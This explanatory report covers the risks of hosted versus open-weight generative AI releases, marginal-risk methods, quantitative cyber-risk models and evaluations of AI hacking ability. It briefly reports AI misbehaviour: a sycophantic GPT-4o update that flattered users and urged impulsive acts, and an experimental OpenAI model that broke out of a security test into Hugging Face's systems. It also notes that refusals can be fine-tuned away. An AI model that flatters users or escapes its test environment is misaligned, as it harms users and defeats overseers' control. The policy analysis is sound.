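# Risks of releasing generative AI without control, and why their size is still poorly known

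## What an uncontrolled release is and which harms are at issue

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. The chatbot ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney both run on such models. A company that has trained a model can let the public use it through a website or app, or it can publish the model as a file for anyone to copy. Both routes have led to crimes and failures, and nobody has a good estimate of the total harm. One reason is that a developer who gives up control over a model can no longer see most of its use.

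### Models, weights and safeguards

A generative model contains a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units. The model's *weights* are the numbers that record the strength of the connections between these units. During training, an algorithm runs billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjusts the weights after each mistake, until the network can continue a sentence or complete a picture in the style of the examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. But the trained weights are stored in a file, which can be copied for almost nothing.

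*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing power than the original training, so many people who could never build a model can fine-tune one.

A *safeguard* is any measure meant to stop harmful use. Developers put some safeguards into the weights by fine-tuning the model to refuse requests for, say, a nerve-agent recipe. They put others around the model, such as filters that scan requests and answers, or bans on abusive accounts. ChatGPT is a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat window, web access and content checks. Someone who downloads a set of weights gets only the model and has to supply the rest. When OpenAI published two models for download, it called the accompanying report a "model card" rather than a "system card"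 because other people would build the systems (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). OpenAI warned that in some settings those people would need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own products.

### Release as a scale

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) examines how developers released their systems between 2018 and 2022 and sets out six levels of access, though arguments about release often treat a model as either open or closed.

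| Level | What people outside the developer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know that the model exists | Gopher (DeepMind) |
| Gradual or staged | Use what the developer has released so far, while it studies the effects | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
| Hosted | Send requests through the developer's own website or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API (a channel for requests from other software) | Build the model into their own products, and sometimes fine-tune it on the developer's servers | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
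| Downloadable | Copy, run and modify the weights | OPT-175B (Meta) |
| Fully open | All of this, with the training data, code and documentation as well | BLOOM (BigScience) |

The further down the table a release falls, the more thoroughly outsiders can examine the model and the less its developer can control it. Solaiman treats this as a trade-off. Keeping a model closed may limit misuse but also concentrates power in the few rich companies that can train such systems.

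Unlike the other levels on the list, staged release describes a timetable rather than a state. In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and used the time to research possible harms with outside partners. In 2022 Stability AI planned to release a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion first and the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted launch. How openly a model is released therefore depends on the developer's security as well as its intentions.

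The biggest step on the scale is from API access to download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) reduces the scale to this one distinction, on the grounds that many of the feared risks arise when developers give up exclusive control of the weights. Users can reach a *hosted model* only through a service whose provider keeps the weights, whereas anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an *open-weight model*. People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly, since most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code.

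An *uncontrolled setting* is one where the developer has little control over who uses the model, what they use it for, how they modify it, and whether it can be withdrawn. Control is a matter of degree, and developers of some hosted services have less of it than the word "closed" suggests.

### The powers a developer keeps or loses

A company that hosts its model can choose its users, for example by checking identities or admitting only vetted researchers. It can watch what they do and filter requests and answers. It can also patch the model when someone finds a fault, or withdraw it.

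Publishing the weights weakens or ends each of these powers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone running the model can trivially switch off any filters the developer ships with the weights. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to remove, but enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo them in any model. Nobody can monitor use from a central point, and a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it.

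Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where most people look for models, can still take down a model after its release. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to casual malicious users. Removal does not stop a determined person from finding a copy elsewhere.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five distinctive properties of open-weight models: broader access, greater customisability, local adaptation and use, no way to rescind access, and no way to monitor or moderate use. Some of these properties are hard to separate. For example, running a model on a laptop with no connection to its maker gives the user privacy because the maker cannot monitor its use.

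Two OpenAI releases in 2025 illustrate the difference. On 24 April the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the problem got through because the automated tests generally looked good, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and none of the pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched anyway. By Sunday 27 April, usage signals and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

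In August of the same year OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues found had more than 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face. If a similar fault were found in that model, OpenAI could release a better version and urge people to switch, but it could not make them. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that determined attackers could fine-tune the weights to get past refusals, and that it would have no way to add mitigations or revoke access. OpenAI might also take longer to learn of a fault. Several days of live usage data exposed the GPT-4o problem, but the company has no comparable data for the gpt-oss models because it does not serve them through ChatGPT or its API. This does not mean that gpt-oss has done more harm. The documented fault was in the hosted model, and it reached the public before OpenAI stopped it.

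Even for a hosted model, the four powers are weaker in practice than in principle once the service is open to everybody. The power to choose users is one example. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. Access was back by 1 July, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). Anthropic could at least withdraw the models abruptly, which no publisher of weights can do.

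Filtering is also imperfect. Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes get harmful answers out of protected systems by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps, and that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. Account holders share passwords. Competitors can also train a smaller model on a hosted model's answers, a technique called distillation, which reproduces some of the hosted model's abilities outside the provider's control without access to the weights.

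Ease of use matters as much as formal access. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a good chat interface makes a model usable by malicious people with few technical skills, and that people have already consulted popular chatbots in connection with terrorist attacks. By contrast, running Meta's large open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight specialised processors, which cost about $200,000 before servers and electricity. A free chatbot may well give more ability to more people than a large open-weight model does. The comparison changes for small models, some of which run on a personal computer.

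### The benefits claimed for open weights

The most common reason given for publishing weights, despite these losses of control, is research. People who hold the weights can look inside a model, test it for flaws and repeat each other's experiments without the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with the dangers, credit the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Defenders against cyberattacks may also need open weights. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face's systems. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, reports that Hugging Face investigated the attack with a Chinese open-weight model because safety restrictions had stopped commercial American models from analysing some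 of the malicious code.

The commercial arguments for open-weight models are privacy and cost. A firm that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to anyone, and Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, adds that open-weight models are often cheaper. Solaiman and colleagues are more cautious about cost, saying that long-term costs can be lower, depending on the model and how heavily people use it, but that the initial outlay is high. They also count it as a benefit that a local copy never changes unless its owner changes it, although the same property makes faults in it hard to patch.

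Another argument for releasing weights is that if only a handful of companies can run or alter the best models, those companies decide what the models do and for whom. With the weights, a university or a small firm can adapt a model to a minority language that no large provider would support. Hardware costs limit this benefit, since a model that is free to download may still be too expensive for many researchers to run. Open-weight models are nevertheless in demand. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese-built and open-weight, and the best of them trail the leading hosted models by months rather than years.

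### Three categories of risk

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. All three can follow from either kind of release.

*Malicious use* means deliberately using a model to do harm, through fraud, blackmail, political manipulation, cyberattacks or work on biological and chemical weapons. According to Solaiman and colleagues, people used early versions of two hosted models, ChatGPT and Google's Bard, to write malicious code. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

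*Malfunctions* can cause harm without bad intent. A model may fabricate facts, write faulty code or give misleading advice. The most extreme scenarios in this category involve AI systems operating outside anyone's control. The GPT-4o update was a malfunction in a hosted model. An open-weight model could malfunction at a clinic that has downloaded it to summarise patient records. A summary with an invented detail could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the US standards agency's profile for generative AI, gives this example for fabricated content in general. If the developer later found and fixed the flaw, the clinic would go on running the old version until somebody there replaced it.

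*Systemic risks* come from wide use across a society, even where no single use is criminal or faulty. Companion apps, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, are a case that can arise with a hosted service. Bengio and colleagues put their users in the tens of millions and say that a small share show patterns of increased loneliness and reduced social engagement, though lonely people may also be likelier to seek out such an app. An open-weight case is what NIST calls an algorithmic monoculture. Suppose that many lenders download the same model to screen applications. An error in it could then turn the same person away everywhere. This could happen with a hosted model too, but there the provider could correct the error for every lender at once. (The European Union's AI Act also speaks of "systemic risk", and means something else by it: large-scale harm from the most capable models.)

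Other lists cover different harms, and each omits some that another includes. For their 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues kept to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the 2025 edition had covered. NIST's list of twelve risks includes all four. But NIST considered only risks with some existing evidence and set aside speculative ones from more advanced future systems, which would include loss of control.

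### Scope and magnitude

The *scope* of a risk is the range of harms, people and places that it covers. Its *magnitude* is how much harm to expect, which combines how often the harm happens with how bad each case is. (NIST uses "magnitude" more narrowly, for the consequences alone, and calls the combination with probability "risk".) In its simplest form:

magnitude = number of uses × share of uses that end in harm × average severity of a case

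The name of a category cannot replace this sum, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a hosted service answers a billion requests a day and one in ten million helps a fraudster to succeed, which makes 100 frauds a day. Now suppose that criminals run a modified open-weight model, make 10,000 requests a day and succeed with one in a hundred, which also makes 100 frauds a day. Both cases count as "malicious use", but they differ in every term that a regulator might try to change. The provider of the hosted service can at least count its requests. For the open-weight model, the best public figure is usually the number of downloads, which is a poor measure of use because one copy may sit unused or serve thousands of people.

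The average also obscures how severe individual events are. Frequent small frauds and a single catastrophe every few decades can have the same expected harm, but few people would treat them as the same problem.

The scope of a harm is also hard to judge from a list. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while Bengio and colleagues think the figure is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Models also tend to perform worse in languages that are rare in their training data. The same listed risk can therefore harm people differently depending on where they live. Incidents of AI-assisted scams and intimate images made without consent are well documented, but Bengio and colleagues find little systematic data on how common or severe they are. NIST concedes that some risks of generative AI are hard to scope because they are unknown, and that others are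 known but hard to estimate because the users, uses and outputs vary so much.

Any estimate of the harm's size also needs a baseline. Some fraudsters would have succeeded with a search engine or an older model, so the estimate should count only the harm a new release adds, called its *marginal risk*. Governments may have to act before anyone has measured this risk, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the *evidence dilemma*.

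## How the size of a release's risk is reasoned about

Before the public has used a model's weights, a developer deciding whether to publish them has to judge how much harm the release would add. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, called this added harm, or marginal risk, the critical question and thought the evidence on it quite limited. In January 2025, the first *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that people should judge greater openness by its marginal risk, but this consensus did not produce an estimate of that risk.

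### Six steps towards marginal risk

Much the same group of researchers, led by Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, turned the idea into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They adapted it from threat modelling in computer security, where analysts work out who might attack a system and how. One case they work through is the creation of fake sexual images of real people without their consent.

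1. Name the threat. The analyst describes the misuse, the people who would commit it and their resources. Here they are mostly individuals and online groups who target acquaintances or public figures.
2. Establish the existing risk. People had faked such images in Photoshop for years, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques.
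3. List the existing defences. Social media platforms can take images down, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across them.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Users can fine-tune an open-weight image model to depict one particular person. Once somebody shares the tuned model, people with no expertise can use it far more easily than Photoshop. Several real incidents had already caused clear harm.
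5. Judge how easily new defences could deal with the addition. Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading. Platforms can act against models built for this purpose and against the images themselves, but less so on encrypted channels.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The main one here is that people will go on misusing the models already in circulation, even if later ones have robust safeguards.

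Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open-weight models add considerable risk in this case, but they judged the added risk to be low for software that searches automatically for security flaws. Attackers had used such tools for years, the researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open-weight model, and defenders could use the same models to find flaws first. They made this judgment in February 2024, assuming that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could find previously unknown flaws and that there was more evidence of attackers using AI. Anyone repeating the analysis today would first have to re-examine that assumption.

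Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, against their six steps. Six of the seven were incomplete. A study of pandemic viruses identified the threat clearly but did not compare the model's help with what anyone could find on the internet. A study of personalised scam emails said little about how well existing email filters would catch them. Another, on disinformation, showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write. It left out the cost of distributing it, which is probably much larger. The exception was a study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Kapoor and colleagues are careful to say that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily a wrong one. It just can't show, on its own, that open weights have added risk. (Nor can it show that they haven't.)

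Many evaluations still seem to lack systematic comparisons with existing tools and hosted models. In November 2026, Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that this is true of most current evaluations. They work at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. Their judgement deserves some caution because they support it by citing the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 rather than a new survey.

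The choice of comparison can determine how large the risk appears. In the fourth step, an analyst can compare an open release with the world as it stands or with an alternative, such as releasing the same model through an API. To compare it with an API release, the analyst has to find out how well the API's safeguards work. If users can easily get round them, publishing the weights adds less risk than it seems to.

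Even a complete analysis does not settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh benefits against risks or count what society loses when a developer withholds a model. The method also covers only harms that someone has thought of.

### When each release becomes the next one's baseline

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that small additions accumulate. Bengio and colleagues warn that total risk can grow substantially even if the risk added by each release looks acceptable. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises losses from some kind of fraud by no more than 10% over their current level. Ten successive releases that each add exactly 10% would all pass, and together they would raise losses to 2.6 times the starting level.

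One reply is that marginal risk is still the right measure for a single decision. Withholding the tenth model would prevent only the risk that model adds, because the first nine would remain in circulation. The method's fourth step also allows hypothetical comparisons, so an analyst doesn't have to use the latest baseline and could measure losses against a fixed year, or against a world in which nobody publishes models above a certain level. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the level at which they should stop releasing.

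This reply is weaker when several developers decide at about the same time. If two companies plan to publish equally capable models in the same month, each can truthfully say that its own release will add almost no risk, given the other's. Yet if both held back, the harm would not happen. Neither company's marginal risk includes the harm they cause together, so somebody has to assess the two releases jointly.

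A moving baseline is hard to avoid, even in Tse and colleagues' own proposal. They would give the most intensive review to open-weight models that exceed the best hosted ones, and lighter review to models well below that frontier. As the frontier advances, a model that would once have received the most intensive review could receive a lighter one, although it is no less capable. But they also propose "red lines" defined by unacceptable outcomes, not by comparison with other models. Whether a release crosses one depends partly on how much harm a society can withstand and recover from. The acceptable level of capability could then rise because defences had improved, which is a better reason than rivals having released something similar.

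### Multiplying uncertain factors

Kapoor and colleagues' method leads to verdicts such as "low" or "considerable", whereas quantitative risk models are designed to produce numbers. An analyst splits a scenario into factors, estimates a range for each and combines the ranges. Businesses already do this for cyberattacks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a leading method, Factor Analysis of Information Risk, which expresses the result as an expected loss in dollars per year.

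An invented case shows how the uncertainty builds up. Criminals use a newly released model for one kind of fraud, and an analyst applies the formula for magnitude to the attempts they make in a year:

expected harm = attempts a year × chance of success × harm per success

The analyst's middle estimates are 1,000 attempts a year, a 2% chance that each succeeds and a loss of $100,000 per success, which multiply to $2 million a year. But for each factor, the top of the analyst's 90% confidence range is ten times the bottom. The range for attempts, for example, is about 320 to 3,200 a year.

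Multiplying the three lowest values together, and then the three highest, would give a thousandfold range, which is too wide because all three factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme at once. If the errors are independent and each factor follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, the analyst can combine the ranges by taking the square root of the sum of their squared widths, measured in powers of ten. Each tenfold range is one power of ten wide, so the combined width is √(1² + 1² + 1²) = 1.73 powers of ten. Since 10^1.73 is about 54, the 90% range for annual harm is 54-fold, from roughly $270,000 to $15 million.

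If a good study narrows the chance of success to a twofold range, or 0.30 powers of ten, the total uncertainty becomes √(1² + 1² + 0.30²) = 1.45 powers of ten, which is still about 28-fold. Even perfect knowledge of that factor would leave a 26-fold uncertainty. A randomised trial of what people can do with a model usually estimates only this factor. The total would fall to about threefold only if the analyst knew all three factors to within a twofold range.

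The assumption of independence is optimistic, because an analyst who overestimates criminals might set all three factors too high. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the range would be thousandfold. Multiplying middle estimates also understates the average harm, because a lognormal distribution has a long upper tail. Here the average is about $4.2 million, roughly twice the analyst's estimate of $2 million.

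Relative changes are easier to estimate. If a model raises the chance of success from 2% to 3% and changes nothing else, losses rise by half, however many attempts there are. That might be enough for a developer comparing two ways of releasing a model, but a government deciding how much to spend on fraud prevention would want the figure in dollars, which would still be uncertain by a factor of 26.

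### A published model of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents models of this kind for nine types of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. According to a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), historical data are too scarce to fill in such models, so experts estimate the values. A computer then draws a random value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, also works for factors that don't follow a lognormal distribution.

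In one of the nine scenarios, criminal groups of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues first estimated what would happen without AI. To estimate the number of groups, they started with 700 affiliates, the crews that carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others. They then multiplied by the shares that are skilled enough, are interested in companies of this size, steal data as well as encrypting it, and get in by exploiting a software flaw. Some of these shares were little better than guesses. For example, published figures for how often ransomware attacks involve data theft ranged from 30% to 96%. The best estimate was about 10 groups, with a 90% range of 1 to 40.

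The number of attempts per group was also hard to estimate. An estimate from staff time gave 150 a year, one from past successes gave 350, and one from how often a group would need a payout to stay motivated gave 400. Murray and colleagues settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. If the number of groups and the attempts per group were independent and lognormal, a simplification Murray and colleagues do not make, the total number of attempts would be uncertain by about 63-fold, even before accounting for the chance of success and the damage.

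An attack fails if any necessary step fails, so its chance of success is itself a product of the chances of each step. The ransomware scenario has eleven such steps, including getting into the network, moving through it and copying data out. To use invented figures, if each step worked 80% of the time, the attack would succeed about 9% of the time, close to the roughly 10% that Murray and colleagues estimate without AI. If each step worked 90% of the time, the attack would succeed about 31% of the time. Modest help at every step could therefore raise an attacker's chance of success more than a great deal of help at one.

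Murray and colleagues estimated the effect of AI by asking how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill. They invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and the nine who accepted estimated these changes for the ransomware scenario, discussed their estimates and then revised them. This took so much time that Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts for the other eight scenarios.

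In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, or for most of the uncertainty. In the other two scenarios the expected damage fell, partly because the language model gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which cut off the high values. The simulated experts were also more cautious than the human experts, whose estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as large in the one scenario both groups assessed. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They published the numbers so that specialists could see exactly where they disagree, which is harder with words like "considerable".

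The risk models leave out the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted use of the AI, which is central to arguments about open weights. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have such use, reasoning that determined people can get past the safeguards even on leading hosted models. They suggest that a later version could multiply the result by this probability. It would be close to one for an open-weight model, at least for attackers who can run it, and for a hosted model it would depend on how well the safeguards held. Without this factor, the risk models can estimate how much a capable AI would help criminals, but not how much difference publishing the weights makes.

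### Deciding before the evidence arrives

Developers and governments usually have to act on less evidence than this. Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Since the best open-weight models trail the hosted ones by only months, researchers may have little time to measure the effects of a dangerous new ability before anyone can download a model that has it.

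Open weights add an asymmetry to this dilemma because a company cannot take them back once it has published them, whereas a company that only hosts its model can still publish the weights later. Waiting therefore keeps the choice open, which is valuable in itself if the company might learn something in the meantime.

In a second invented example, a model would bring 10 arbitrary units of benefit in its first year and 40 in later years. There is a one-in-ten chance that it has a dangerous flaw, which would cause 30 units of harm in the first year and 270 later if the model stayed in circulation. A year of study would certainly reveal the flaw if it existed.

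| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 10 + 40 − 0.1 × (30 + 270) | 20 |
| Wait a year, then publish if there is no flaw | 0.9 × 40 | 36 |
| Host for a year, then publish if there is no flaw | 10 − 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 40 | 43 |

Hosting the model first is the best of the three options, because the company can withdraw it if the flaw appears. Waiting is second best, and publishing now is third, even though its expected value is positive.

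Different assumptions can reverse the first two results. If the company learned nothing during the year of waiting, it would still publish a year later and expect 40 − 0.1 × 270 = 13 units, less than if it had published at once. And if the first year's benefit were 30 units instead of 10, publishing now would be worth 40 units, more than waiting. So irreversibility is a good reason to delay only if the delay produces information and doesn't give up too much benefit.

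The example also makes the hosted option look better than it is. It assumes that a hosted model brings the same benefits as open weights, which isn't true for a hospital that can't send its records to an outside company. How people use a hosted model also may not show what they would do with a modified copy. And if a rival publishes an equivalent model during the year, the company will have accepted the disadvantages of waiting and prevented little harm.

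Some developers release models in this order. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI, citing the risk of misuse, first let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3. It planned to widen access and offer an API next, then release the full weights once its safety evaluations were complete.

### The case for open release and the costs of delay

*Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should release models openly if they do so responsibly. Its main precedent is open-source software. More than 60% of websites run on open-source server programs such as Apache and Nginx, and a 2021 European Union report concluded that the economic benefits of open-source software greatly outweigh its costs. Eiras and colleagues expect similar gains from open AI models. Besides the familiar benefits for research and neglected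 languages, they argue that developers who build on these models would no longer depend on a supplier who might remove a model without warning, and that open scrutiny would improve public trust.

In a longer version of the paper, *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024), Eiras and colleagues count irreversibility, the inability to roll back a model or force an update, as a net negative. But they judge that the benefits outweigh the risks overall. They would have governments regulate harmful uses of AI and leave its open development unrestricted. Developers would be liable for misuse only if they had built a model to encourage it. Eiras and colleagues extend the argument to much more capable future systems, where they expect openness to help researchers make AI safe and to prevent a few organisations from holding all the power, though they admit that debate about such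 systems is highly speculative.

The comparison with software is imperfect because, as Eiras and colleagues acknowledge, generative AI raises distinct problems, including its potential for harmful as well as beneficial use. Their case also assumes more openness than most open-weight releases provide. Unless they say otherwise, they use "open source" to mean that a developer shares everything, including data and code. The 40 language models they examined were fairly balanced between open and closed weights, but developers had mostly withheld the training data and safety tests. An outsider who has only the weights gets fewer of the benefits that Eiras and colleagues describe, and society still bears the risk of a model that nobody can recall.

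The argument for the near and middle term also assumes that capabilities follow a predictable curve without radical improvement, an assumption that was easier to accept in 2024 than it is now.

Still, the case includes losses that a risk assessment can easily miss. If a developer delays a release by a year, some research doesn't happen and some users go without a model in their own language. Rules can also do harm. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues warned in 2023 that licensing schemes and liability for later misuse would probably hurt open developers disproportionately. Developers who publish weights have little power to prevent that misuse.

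The benefits lost by holding a model back are as uncertain in size as the harm from releasing it. Eiras and colleagues sort the effects of openness into positive and negative, but this does not show how much of one would offset the other, and they concede that the evidence is partial. Kapoor and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to openness, say the size of its economic benefits is largely undocumented. In the invented example, publishing at once was better than waiting when the first year's benefit was 30 units and worse when it was 10, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth for a real model.

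### The numbers that theory cannot supply

An analyst can use theory to decide which comparison to make and how to multiply the factors, but not to find their values. The link between test scores and real attacks is especially weak. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect performance on a hacking test to a change in any of their four factors, so they relied on expert judgement. Controlled trials could replace some of that judgement, but nobody can run a realistic trial of state spies attacking a government. Forecasts, which are also judgements, can fill a gap in the data.

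Another reason damage per attack is hard to estimate is that a few catastrophes may account for much of the expected harm, and experts estimating an average find it hard to allow for events they have never seen. Murray and colleagues did not model these extremes separately. They also left out most of what defenders might do in response, partly because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders will.

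Even the number of attempts depends on what counts as one. Murray and colleagues cite a report of 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022, which would mean about 160,000 a year for each person they think was involved. When they counted only attempts to exploit a flaw in a chosen victim's system, one of their own estimates was about 35 a year per person.

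## What tests of released models show

Murray and colleagues had to ask experts how much a model's hacking skill would raise an attacker's chances of success, but the skill itself is easier to measure. In a *capability evaluation*, testers give a model tasks, usually shortly before or after its release, and record how many it completes. These tests often provide the first independent evidence about a new model. In 2026, several of the most detailed tests dealt with cyberattacks.

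### A lag of four to seven months

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares the hacking ability of open-weight and hosted models. It describes two kinds of test.

One is a set of 70 short tasks, each of which tests a particular skill, such as attacking a website or working out how a program operates without its source code. AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen call for a technical background but little knowledge of security, while the eight hardest usually take somebody with more than ten years in the field. Every model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the words and fragments of words in which a language model reads and writes.)

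The other is a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that the model has to attack without human help. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI counted the steps it completed. A range tests both separate skills and the ability to carry out a long plan, since a model that fails at one step may never reach the next.

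For each open-weight model, AISI then looked for a hosted model with similar scores and counted the months between their releases. The costs in the table are averages for tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Open-weight model | Hosted model with similar results on the short tasks | Lag | Cost per task, open-weight | Cost per task, hosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.AI) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 4 months | $6.12 | $15.17 |
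| DeepSeek V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 5 months | $0.28 | $12.50 |

In the test The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag behind closed models at 4 to 7 months. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, also matched the model with Opus 4.6 in hacking, a lag of four months. But CAISI rated its overall abilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, so the size of the lag depends on the skill.

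Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro. The extra runs would help if each had some small chance of success, but not if the model always got stuck at the same step. V4-Pro completed fewer steps than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a hosted model that was seven months older and not the best of its time.

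AISI attaches several caveats to these results. It treats results from the ranges as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has only a few ranges. A stalled run also doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The results cover only hacking.

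Chance also affects the results. If the 70 tasks were a random sample of all such tasks, a success rate of 50% would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. For the eight hardest tasks alone, it would be about 18 points. Because all the models attempted the same tasks, comparisons between them are less affected by chance than these figures suggest, but the true success rates of two models with "similar" results could still differ by several points.

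A lag measured in the past may not last, either. In April 2026 two hosted models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight models would repeat these advances.

### GLM-5.3, tested by its maker, governments and a rival

Part of the answer came the next month, when Z.AI announced GLM-5.3. The company had trained this model specifically to find security flaws and held back the weights for two weeks of safety checks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.AI reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which put it ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those two models still beat it on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks. There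 GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than double its predecessor's result, as ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports. (Zhipu is Z.AI's older name.)

The 54.4% score on ExploitBench includes credit for partial progress, so it doesn't mean that just over half the attacks worked. According to CAISI's description, the test uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of the software and the official repair, and builds the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for up to 16 achievements, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker likes. A model could score well by making partial progress on most of the flaws, even if it completed few of the attacks.

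Z.AI also tested the model on real software. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that the model found 2,436 flaws, some about 40 years old, in 269 projects. SC Media describes 1,097 of them as medium-to-high in severity, whereas Axios says that more than 1,000 were critical or high, which would be much more alarming. SC Media adds that GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests.

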